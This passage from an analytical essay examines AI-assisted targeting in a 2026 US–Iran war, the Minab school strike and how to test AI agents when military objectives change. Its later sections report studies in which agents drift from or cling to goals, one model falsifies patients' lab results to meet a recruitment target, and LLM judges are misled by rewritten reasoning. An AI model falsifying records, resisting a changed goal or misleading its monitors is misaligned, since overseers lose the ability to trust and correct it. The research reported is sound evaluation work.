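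Secrecy makes even a simple comparison of strikes with and without AI difficult. Nadibaidze and colleagues found that people without privileged access can rarely identify what part a decision-support system played in a particular use of force. Military commands may not know either. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior American official said AI had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, while US Central Command later said it "did not know".

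Armed forces could improve their evaluations by recording, for each strike, whether software had proposed the target, which rules applied and what the strike was meant to achieve. They could then compare strikes that officers had approved under the same rules and for the same purpose. To establish cause and effect, they would still need chance variation like that in Vietnam, where rounding led to the bombing of one hamlet but not another almost exactly like it.

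## The 2026 war with Iran

Researchers have no comparable chance variation to work with in the American war with Iran, but they can use dated public records to compare the stated aims with the strikes over time. President Trump announced his aims in speeches and posts, and US Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals of the targets it had struck.

### From four objectives to a blockade

Trump's reasons for fighting changed before the first strike. In January, when Iran's government was killing protesters, he said he might intervene to protect them. Later he spoke of using force to pressure Iran into a nuclear deal, but talks were still under way when he joined Israel's attack on 28 February, according to Tabatabai in *Trump's Shifting Objectives in Iran and How the War Could End*.

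The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Trump called on Iranians to rise up. He soon said that the war was not about regime change. After critics called his aims unclear, he and his aides set out four objectives on 2 March, as Tandon (2026) reported in *Bombing Iran, Trump has 'epic fury' but endgame undefined*. The United States would destroy Iran's missiles and its ability to make more, annihilate its navy, ensure it never obtained a nuclear weapon, and stop it from arming and directing militant groups abroad. Trump expected the campaign to take four or five weeks.

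The list of war aims mixed tasks that military force can finish, such as destroying missiles and ships, with results that it can't deliver alone. Bombing can influence Iran's future leaders, but it can't control whether they build a nuclear weapon or pay militias in ten years' time.

Analysts disagreed that week about the purpose behind the list. Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, thought Trump had a clearer idea of what he wanted to avoid, another long war, than of what he wanted to achieve. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute thought the hope was for "regime implosion". The historian Max Boot suspected Trump was staying ambiguous so he could claim victory whatever happened.

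A staff that accepted Parsi's reading would have ranked police and internal-security headquarters near the top of its target list, while a staff working only from the four objectives would have put missile depots and warships first. CENTCOM's public language fitted both sets of priorities. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) described the command's task as dismantling "the Iranian regime’s security apparatus", and CENTCOM still used the same words in April. A fact sheet is publicity, and the actual orders may have been more precise.

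Iran responded to the attack by largely closing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026) notes that reopening the strait was not an original objective because ships could use it freely when the war began. On 20 March Trump wrote that the United States was "very close to meeting our objectives" and was considering winding down the war. *Trump considers "winding down" Iran war without opening Hormuz Strait* (Axios, 2026) called this the strongest signal yet that he was moving towards ending the war, possibly without reopening the strait. On 7 April he declared that the United States had "met and exceeded all Military objectives", but by then he had made reopening the strait a condition for ending the war.

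A ceasefire followed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 5 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the main operation was over and that peace required Iran to accept Trump's nuclear demands and reopen the strait. The same day Hegseth described the conflict in the strait as "separate and distinct" from the war, according to *Top US General Says Iran’s Attacks ‘Below the Threshold’*. An officer deciding how much a minelayer mattered would have drawn one conclusion from Rubio's statement and a different one from Hegseth's.

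Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* covers the later shifts in Trump's position. On 17 June the two governments signed a one-page, 14-point memorandum calling for an immediate end to hostilities, an open strait and 60 days of talks on a final nuclear deal. Trump said it achieved "everything we set out to accomplish". The memorandum soon collapsed, and on 8 July he said he didn't want to deal with Iran any more. American aircraft then bombed the coast around the strait for 13 nights in a row. On 24 July Trump said the United States could end the war by continuing to fight or by making a deal, which he called a "smarter strategy".

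Trump did not stick with either option for long. On 19 August he announced an economic operation to isolate Iran, relying mainly on an existing naval blockade. By late November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was calling it "Operation Economic Outcast", according to JNS's *US destroys Iranian mine-laying drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Tuzara Post's *U.S. Strikes IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island, Citing Self-Defense* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that he no longer needed a peace agreement, though the newsletter says it could not verify the fighting it describes. On 3 December he praised the blockade for working "without even using major force" and added that he could end the war very quickly.

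### Strike totals and a list that ran short

The table puts Trump's stated purposes beside the force that the United States was using at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said he wanted or had achieved | What US forces were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February–2 March | An Iranian uprising, then four objectives | Striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours |
| 20 March | Nearly done; might leave the strait closed | About 6,000 targets by 12 March, over 11,000 by 28 March |
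| 7 April | Military objectives exceeded; strait must reopen | Over 13,000 targets by 6 April |
| 17 June | Everything achieved through the memorandum | Agreed to stop fighting |
| 8–24 July | No more deals, then a deal or more force | Bombing for 13 consecutive nights |
| 19 August | Economic isolation of Iran | Blockade |
| 3 December | Pressure without major force | Blockade, with occasional strikes |

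The first-day figure comes from US military statements collected in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). The later totals come from the fact sheet for the first 13 days, CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April. Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026) gives CENTCOM's one-month figure as 12,300 targets. The often-repeated claim that the United States struck 13,000 targets in a month slightly overstates the pace, because that total dates from 6 April, day 38 of the war.

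Subtracting each total from the next gives a rough daily rate. After the first day's 1,000 targets, US forces struck about 420 a day up to day 13, about 310 a day up to day 29 and about 220 a day up to day 38. Manson puts the number of targets Maven could process at 5,000 a day. Processing a target doesn't mean approving it, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that aircraft, munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets limited the campaign more than the speed of finding targets did.

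Advocates also cannot credit software with the whole opening attack. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that it was the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. AI had more room to make a difference with the targets that turned up during the fighting. Caine counted over 4,000 of these by 8 April, a little under a third of the total, according to IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* (2026).

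The July bombing had a narrower purpose, to break Iran's hold on the strait. By 16 July the US was bombing Iran at the heaviest rate since the start of the war, according to McIntyre's *US is bombing Iran at the heaviest rate* (2026). Five days later, Axios judged in *Iran mediators push new ceasefire as Trump eyes all-out war* (2026) that ten nights of bombing had failed to break that hold. Trump also threatened to destroy a bridge or power station for every ship that Iran attacked, which would have added targets chosen to punish Iran.

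Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, then advised his superiors to stop. Axios's *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) cites two sources who said he believed that two weeks of strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, that US forces had already hit most of the designated targets, and that continuing at that level was pointless. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) makes clear that he meant the targets chosen for the campaign around the strait, though some later accounts suggest the United States had run out of targets in Iran altogether. Cooper said that 20% of the targets designated for Operation Epic Fury, the main air campaign, remained.

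The remaining 20% of the target list probably still numbered in the thousands. If the 13,000 targets struck by April were 80% of the list, about 3,250 were left. If the list excluded the 4,000 targets found during the fighting, the other 9,000 made up the 80% and about 2,250 were left. Either way, Cooper could have kept the strike count rising for weeks, but he advised against doing so unless Trump decided to return to full-scale war.

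Trump paused the strikes on Friday 24 July, partly on Cooper's advice. Vice President JD Vance also had doubts about widening the war, and Caine warned that CENTCOM was running low on interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. Omani officials were also arriving in Tehran for talks the Americans didn't want to disrupt. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* reports that US forces had fired over 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that replacing these and another type of cruise missile could take nearly four years.

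The pause was a change of aim that was easy to pass down the chain of command. Officials had brought Trump a new strike plan for the day, and he told the military to hold fire. Units can obey that order without anyone re-ranking a target or rewriting a prompt. An order to keep bombing but spare whatever the Omani talks required would have been harder to carry out.

### The administration's case

The administration can reasonably argue that its objectives were clear and that its forces met them. Trump listed four objectives within three days of the first strike and declared the military ones complete after about five and a half weeks, close to his forecast. Caine said the campaign had destroyed around 80% of Iran's air defences and hit 450 storage sites for ballistic missiles and 800 for drones, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Rubio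 told lawmakers in June that Iran no longer had a navy and would need years to rebuild its arms industry.

Preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon also remained an aim, as Axios acknowledges in its history of Trump's changing plans. On this view, Trump changed his methods, from bombing to diplomacy to economic pressure, while pursuing the same main result. The strait became an aim because Iran closed it, and a government would be foolish to ignore such a move because reopening the strait was not among its original aims. Under the Joint Chiefs' targeting manual, commanders are expected to revise their guidance for this reason.

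This defence is stronger for the nuclear aim than for the others. Trump added protecting America's Middle Eastern allies to the aims in March, then threatened in August to bomb one of them, Oman, if it got "in the way" over the strait. Officials sometimes listed Iran's arms industry as a separate objective and sometimes left it out. They said less and less about Iran's support for militant groups.

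The closure of the strait was also foreseeable. Caine warned Trump in several briefings before the war that Iran would close it, and Trump replied that Tehran would probably give in first and that the military could handle a closure if it didn't, according to Newser's *Top General Warned of Strait Closure Before War* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal. Trump forecast badly despite Caine's warning. An explicit aim of keeping the strait open might have changed the early target list, though perhaps not by much, since US forces damaged or destroyed more than 30 minelayers in the first 13 days.

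Whether the forces met the objectives depends on the measure. By 6 April they had damaged or destroyed more than 155 Iranian vessels, which was good progress toward the objective of annihilating Iran's navy. But Iran kept harassing shipping with small boats and occasional mines, much as in the invented war, where tankers stayed in port even after warships were sunk. Trump's figure for destroyed missiles fell from 90% in late March, when he included launchers, to 82% in mid-May. Either the first estimate was too high, Iran had recovered some of its losses, or the two figures covered different things.

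Strike totals are least informative about the one aim that never changed, keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran still has about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, probably buried under three sites that the United States and Israel bombed in 2025. Tabatabai cites estimates that this is enough for 10 to 12 weapons. Removing it would require Iran's consent or a large and dangerous deployment of troops. She also fears that the war has strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb, because it brought harder-line leaders to power and convinced them that their other defences were inadequate. If she is right, a strike that destroys a nuclear facility could still make it harder to keep Iran from getting a bomb.

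Merchant traffic is an obvious measure of effectiveness in the strait, but even on this measure accounts differ. CENTCOM said in November that over 4,000 commercial vessels carrying 2 billion barrels of oil had passed through under US military protection in recent months, and that it had cleared Iranian mines from the international routes. Newsweek wrote the same month of the "few oil tankers braving" the strait. In early December, Iran claimed that several tankers had hit mines, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Hormuz* (2026). CENTCOM's count would be easier to interpret alongside a prewar traffic figure.

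### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli campaign, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026).

Sources differ on how many people died. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026, Newsweek) reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168. Iran counts 168 dead, including 123 children, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action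 Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The counts of children are close, so most of the difference is in the number of adults.

The school had once been inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Bloomberg reported that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Staff therefore entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among Maven's recommended targets for the first day.

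Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry also gave reasons why nobody caught the error. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, and CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not required, and the officials didn't know whether one would have revealed the school.

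AI's role is disputed. The officials said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. If nobody had asked for a tool that checks how old records are, Maven worked as specified, and misplaced trust in it could still have helped cause the strike. After Minab, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies.

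In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its report is not binding. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

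The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March and had not published it by 26 November. The public knows its findings only through anonymous officials. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the main inquiry had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while members of Congress tried to force its release through the annual defence bill.

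The Minab case is poor evidence about the effects of unclear war aims. Trump had said plainly that he wanted to destroy Iran's navy, and CENTCOM had put the Revolutionary Guard's naval arm high on its target list. A real naval compound would have been a sensible target for that objective. The school would have stayed on the list even if the war's political purpose had been stated more clearly, because a record misidentified the building.

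Outdated records can also lead to deaths without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used faulty maps and databases. Faster targeting increases the number of such errors a force can make before it discovers the first. Suppose that one record in 500 is badly out of date. A force that strikes 50 targets a day will reach its first bad record after about ten days on average, and can then recheck the rest of its list. At 1,000 targets a day, it will have hit two on average by the end of the first day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

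According to Bloomberg, staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, including an assessment of how each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work through Maven in several minutes. Maven may have saved time mostly on gathering data and matching weapons to targets. But if it saved time on assessing what each strike was for, it shortened the part of the process that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect to become more valuable.

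### Did leaders mistake speed for success?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the Iran war had surprised them. He thinks the AI systems mostly helped forces generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, without establishing whether striking more of them would produce strategic success. He blames an excessive focus on outputs, such as the number of targets struck, and doesn't say that the software malfunctioned.

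CENTCOM's early publicity supports him. The fact sheets for days 29 and 38 give the number of targets struck and vessels damaged or destroyed, but nothing on merchant traffic through the strait, even though the strait's closure was by then the war's most costly result for everyone else. This kind of reporting continued after the bombing ended. CENTCOM reports that the blockade has redirected 163 commercial vessels, which shows that the navy is enforcing the blockade but not whether Iran is any closer to giving up its uranium. By November, though, the command was also reporting protected transits and barrels of oil, which are much closer to measures of effectiveness.

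Feldstein's criticism fits senior officers less well. Caine foresaw the closure of the strait, and Cooper told his superiors in July that further strikes at the same level were pointless. Neither seems to have mistaken a long target list for success in the war. The criticism applies better to political leaders who kept announcing victory, but their statements are weak evidence of what they believed. Trump had reason to claim success early even if he knew that the strike totals proved little.

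Earlier in the war, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related criticism in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, arguing that AI had served operations well and strategy badly, partly because language models flatter their users. His essay starts from a diplomat's remark that he overheard and paraphrased from memory, and it presumes that American leaders used AI for strategy without showing that they did. One reader replied that just before the war DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had put the odds of replacing Iran's regime with an acceptable one at basically zero. Nobody can check that anecdote either, but it illustrates that a bad strategy need not result from bad AI advice.

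Several explanations for the stalled war don't involve AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames strategic air power, which he thinks has failed again, with or without AI. Iran could threaten the strait with fast boats, mines and drones that cost little to replace. Its leaders may also have wanted to inflict enough pain to deter another attack, in which case early American success gave them a reason to keep fighting. The United States was also running short of interceptors and long-range missiles, a shortage that targeting software can't fix. A slower campaign with the same aims and aircraft might also have stalled.

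AI may still have contributed to the outcome. Fast planning may have made a short war look more feasible to Trump than it was, or kept staff busy planning strikes when someone should have been preparing for the closure of the strait. To find out, investigators would need records of the advice he received before 28 February and of how staff used Maven afterwards. The most useful comparison would be between March, when the order was to annihilate the navy, and July, when the bombing was meant to reopen the strait. If staff changed their searches, priorities and measures of success between the two, the chain of command adapted to the new aim. If they reused the March settings, some of July's strikes may have been chosen to serve the earlier aim.

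## Whether a test still holds when the objective changes

Test results, like settings, can go out of date when the objective changes. Suppose the force in the invented war tested how well its detector finds warships while the order was to destroy the enemy's navy. That result is still accurate after the order to reopen the strait, but the force now needs a different measurement.

Any test result depends on a purpose, a setting and a standard of correct behaviour. An analyst who checks every flag can tolerate many false alarms, but far fewer are acceptable when a missile attacks whatever the software flags. A detector that did well over naval ports in clear weather may do worse along a foggy fishing coast. If testers count every frigate as a target, the detector gets credit for finding one that has been in dry dock for a year, even though finding it does not help reopen the strait.

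### The assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case to decide from test results whether to use a system. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for that claim, and an argument that links the two. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that help commanders. The evidence always comes from one version of a system under particular conditions, so the argument has to justify using that evidence to judge the system in the field.

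An assurance case for the detector might look like this before and after the new order.

| | Destroy the navy | Reopen the strait |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Officers can rely on the detector to find warships | Officers can rely on the detector to find craft that threaten tankers |
| **Evidence** | Trial near naval ports: 90% of targets found, 5% of other objects wrongly flagged | The same trial |
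| **Argument** | The trial covered the same kinds of craft, in the same sort of waters | Fails: the trial had few minelayers or fishing boats |

The new order does not change the evidence, but it removes the reason for thinking the evidence relevant. An official who checks only the paperwork will still find a claim, a test report and a signature. Richard and colleagues worry most about this situation, in which a force appears to have assurance but nobody has examined the argument.

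Much test evidence still holds when the objective changes. If testers have shown that the software runs for a week without crashing and can read images from every type of drone, they needn't repeat that work for a new objective. A force can't retest everything whenever its orders change, but it only has to re-examine the claims whose arguments relied on the old objective. It can find those quickly only if the testers wrote their arguments down.

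### Fewer targets, more false alarms

A new objective can make a detector much less trustworthy even if its error rates stay the same. Near the naval ports, 20% of the objects in the images are true targets. The order to reopen the strait moves the detector to the shipping lane, where only 2% of objects are true targets. The table shows the results for 1,000 objects in each place.

| | Naval ports | Shipping lane |
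|---|---|---|
| True targets | 200 | 20 |
| Targets flagged (90%) | 180 | 18 |
| Other objects flagged (5%) | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 of 220 = 82% | 18 of 67 = 27% |

Most flags in the shipping lane are wrong because harmless objects far outnumber targets there. If a correct strike earns 1 point and a mistaken one loses 4, as in the earlier example, striking everything the detector flags near the ports scores 180 − 40 × 4 = 20 points. Doing the same in the lane scores 18 − 49 × 4 = −178.

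The change also makes the detector's scores misleading. Suppose developers calibrated them near the ports, so that a score of 0.97 there means odds of about 32 to 1 that a craft is a missile boat. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds that a craft is a missile boat are 1 to 4 near the ports and 1 to 49 in the lane, about 12 times lower. A score of 0.97 in the lane therefore means odds of only about 2.6 to 1, or a 73% chance. A force that had committed never to strike below 90% would unknowingly break its own rule if it struck at that score. So even a limit meant to apply under every aim depends on someone recalibrating the scores when a new aim sends the detector somewhere new.

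The detector is still useful in the lane, because an analyst has to check only 67 objects instead of 1,000 and will find 18 of the 20 targets among them. The trial supports using the detector to direct an analyst's attention there, but not striking whatever it flags. To make 82% of the flags correct again while still finding 90% of the targets, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4%. Proving this would take a large trial, since at that rate 500 harmless objects would produce only about two false alarms.

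These figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because a new setting usually changes the error rates too. Fishing boats may look more like missile boats than the merchant ships near the ports did. The force also may not know how rare targets are in the lane, but analysts can estimate this by checking a random sample of objects there, including ones the detector didn't flag.

### Patriot in Iraq

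The American Patriot air-defence system had a similar problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computers classify the objects its radar tracks and display them to operators as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them.

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But in March and April they shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar.

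The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the secretary of defense, investigated from August 2003 to June 2004 and called Patriot's performance a "substantial success". The U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which studied the operators' part in the friendly-fire incidents at a general's request, called the rate of friendly fire, 18% of engagements, unacceptable. Of Patriot's 11 engagements, nine were against missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. The two verdicts are compatible because this was a good result for the troops the missiles would have hit but a terrible one for the pilots.

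The conditions in Iraq differed from those Patriot crews had prepared for. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing's finding that Patriot control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied", and they needed better ways to talk directly to pilots. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq didn't launch. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every missile that Patriots shot down. Not every flight passed near a battery, but with so many flights, even a very small chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile was likely to cause deaths.

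The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had also trained against generic threats. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the software was not the only cause.

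Patriot operators had reason to distrust their screens during the war. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with the batteries, told CBS News that the computers showed incoming missiles that didn't exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol pointed out that Iraq's air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aircraft. Postol was a longstanding critic of Patriot and spoke before the inquiries had reported, but his logic is sound, because if no enemy aircraft are flying, any battery that identifies an aircraft as hostile is wrong, however well the system did in tests.

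Patriot is imperfect evidence about changing objectives. Its crews were there to stop missiles throughout the war, and mainly the setting differed from what they had prepared for. The danger was also partly known. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying that the problem behind the incidents was "not exactly a surprise", and that the Board was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve for "a robust fix". More realistic tests might have changed little, because the military hadn't acted on the warning it already had. According to SpaceNews, the Board's complete report is classified and only a summary is public, so outsiders can't fully examine its reasoning.

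### What ordinary tests take for granted

A Patriot battery at least has a fixed task and a known list of inputs, while agents have neither. Richard and colleagues examined how far ordinary testing methods would work for agents. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices rely on. They concluded that all eight hold less well for agents. The table applies these assumptions to an agent managing the invented strait.

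| What testers assume | How the agent could undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Moving a supply ship and moving a convoy's only escort both count as "reassign a vessel" |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sensors and reports to consult |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | An ally joins the operation and connects its own system |
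| Repeated trials come from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | The agent's stored notes alter its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its own priorities |
| Tested parts are a guide to the whole | One agent plans escorts and another plans mine clearance, and both plans use the same ships |
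| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than the watch officer can check them |

Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which found that an attacker could get unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and no military system, but it shows why a military force can't simply add up the test results of its separate agents.

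### Sensible reprioritising or objective drift?

A system's objective can change in two ways after a test. People can give the system a new objective, or the system can gradually depart from the one it has, which is called objective drift. Drift is hard to detect because commanders want an agent to adapt.

Suppose a commander tells an agent to keep the strait open, and overnight it moves four patrol boats from escorting tankers to watching a fishing port. If new intelligence suggests the enemy is loading mines there, the agent has done what the commander would want. If it has come to treat the number of suspicious boats under watch as its goal, it has drifted from its objective. The commander sees the same movement in either case. Richard and colleagues use a similar example, in which an agent coordinates several levels of command. When priorities change at one level, the units below it get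 new tasks, so a misreading of the commander's intent can spread before anyone recognises it.

They found no accepted criterion for telling drift from sensible adaptation. Researchers have proposed indices, but these are new and not standardised. As a practical check, testers could replay the night's events without the intelligence about mines. If the agent still moves the boats, the intelligence wasn't its reason. Testers can already record an agent's inputs and tool results to replay a run, though a replay reproduces only what they recorded.

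Even a perfect replay can't show whether an agent has drifted from its objective if the government never settled what it meant by an open strait. An agent that gives tankers priority over the fishing fleet may be following its orders or departing from them, and testers can't mark it right or wrong until someone decides which ships the strait is supposed to be open for.

### Experiments with changed goals

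The experiments that Richard and colleagues cite avoid this difficulty by giving agents goals with clear right answers. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. News and emails then pushed the agent towards profit without ordering it to change course. They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2.

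All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt also described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore the other goal. This somewhat supports calls for clearer objectives, although a commander can rarely tell a staff to ignore everything but one aim.

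Changing goals was harder for the agents than resisting pressure. In another version, the prompt told them to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents tended to go wrong more by keeping stocks from the earlier phase that they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones. An agent that did the same in the strait might stop proposing warships as targets as soon as the order changed, but leave its earlier proposals in the queue for strikes.

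*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested several models released in 2025 in the same simulation. They did better than the earlier models, showing no more than minor fluctuations under the original pressure. But when they took over a portfolio and message history from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, many of them continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A military agent that takes over the night watch's log could inherit drift in a similar way, especially if an older or cheaper model wrote the log.

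In the experiment closest to a change of war aim, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 rounds, replacing the goal of profit with low emissions, and sent the agent no message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while a version of Claude that reasons before it answers was much better at switching. These results suggest that an officer who rewrites a prompt should also check that the agent's behaviour has changed. Starting a new session might be safer, since a long record of the old behaviour seems to be part of the problem.

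An agent can also acknowledge a new goal without achieving it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 315 customer-service tasks, in many of which a simulated customer changed their request partway through. To count as recovering from a change, an agent only had to acknowledge the new request and not pass the customer to a human. In new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o for completing the tasks, at 69.9% against 59.5%.

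A system that sticks to its objective can be dangerous too. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put 12 models under pressure to hit numerical targets in 40 scenarios. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a medical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Across all scenarios, the rate of serious violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had rates of at least 25%. A test for drift that checked only whether the agent was still pursuing its target would have passed the model that falsified the records, which resembles the inflation of body counts to meet a target. Li and colleagues caution that their rates don't predict how often such incidents would happen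 in real use.

None of these experiments involved military work. The trading agents also had a choice between just two goals, and the correct action for each was fairly clear. A military staff whose goal changes from sinking ships to seeking talks has to work out what the correct actions are. The results also vary with the setting. When Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, most models recovered much better from inherited drift. The experiments are good evidence that a changed goal is worth testing separately, but they are a poor guide to how often a particular military system would fail.

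### Narrower claims with an expiry date

A broad claim such as "the agent is safe for planning" can't be relied on when the objective changes, so Richard and colleagues recommend narrower ones. They start with a mission envelope, which states the role, conditions and limits within which test results apply. The idea comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer specifies the roads, speeds and weather for which it designed a car.

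The detector's envelope might cover pointing out warships and missile boats to an analyst, in daylight, near naval ports, where about a fifth of objects are targets. An officer ordered to reopen the strait could then see that the new task was outside the envelope. He could still use the detector if he had to, but he would know that the trial didn't support that use. Describing an envelope for a staff agent is harder, because a campaign has no equivalent of a speed limit or a class of road. The enemy will also try to push the system into conditions that its testers left out.

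Richard and colleagues want testers to check an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer. An agent might produce a reasonable patrol plan after skipping the latest mine reports or consulting a database it had no authority to use. Testers can record each step and check it against rules about tools, order and permission. They can also use software to block certain actions, such as sending a boat into neutral waters without approval. This works better for limits than for goals, because a program can more easily check whether a boat would cross a boundary on a map than whether a plan would "reassure the shipowners".

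Reading thousands of such records is slow, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. Richard and colleagues think these judges are better for deciding which records a person should read than for certifying a system. The judges' verdicts can change when testers reword the scoring instructions without altering their meaning. Khalifa and colleagues found in 2026 that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions the same, could raise the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

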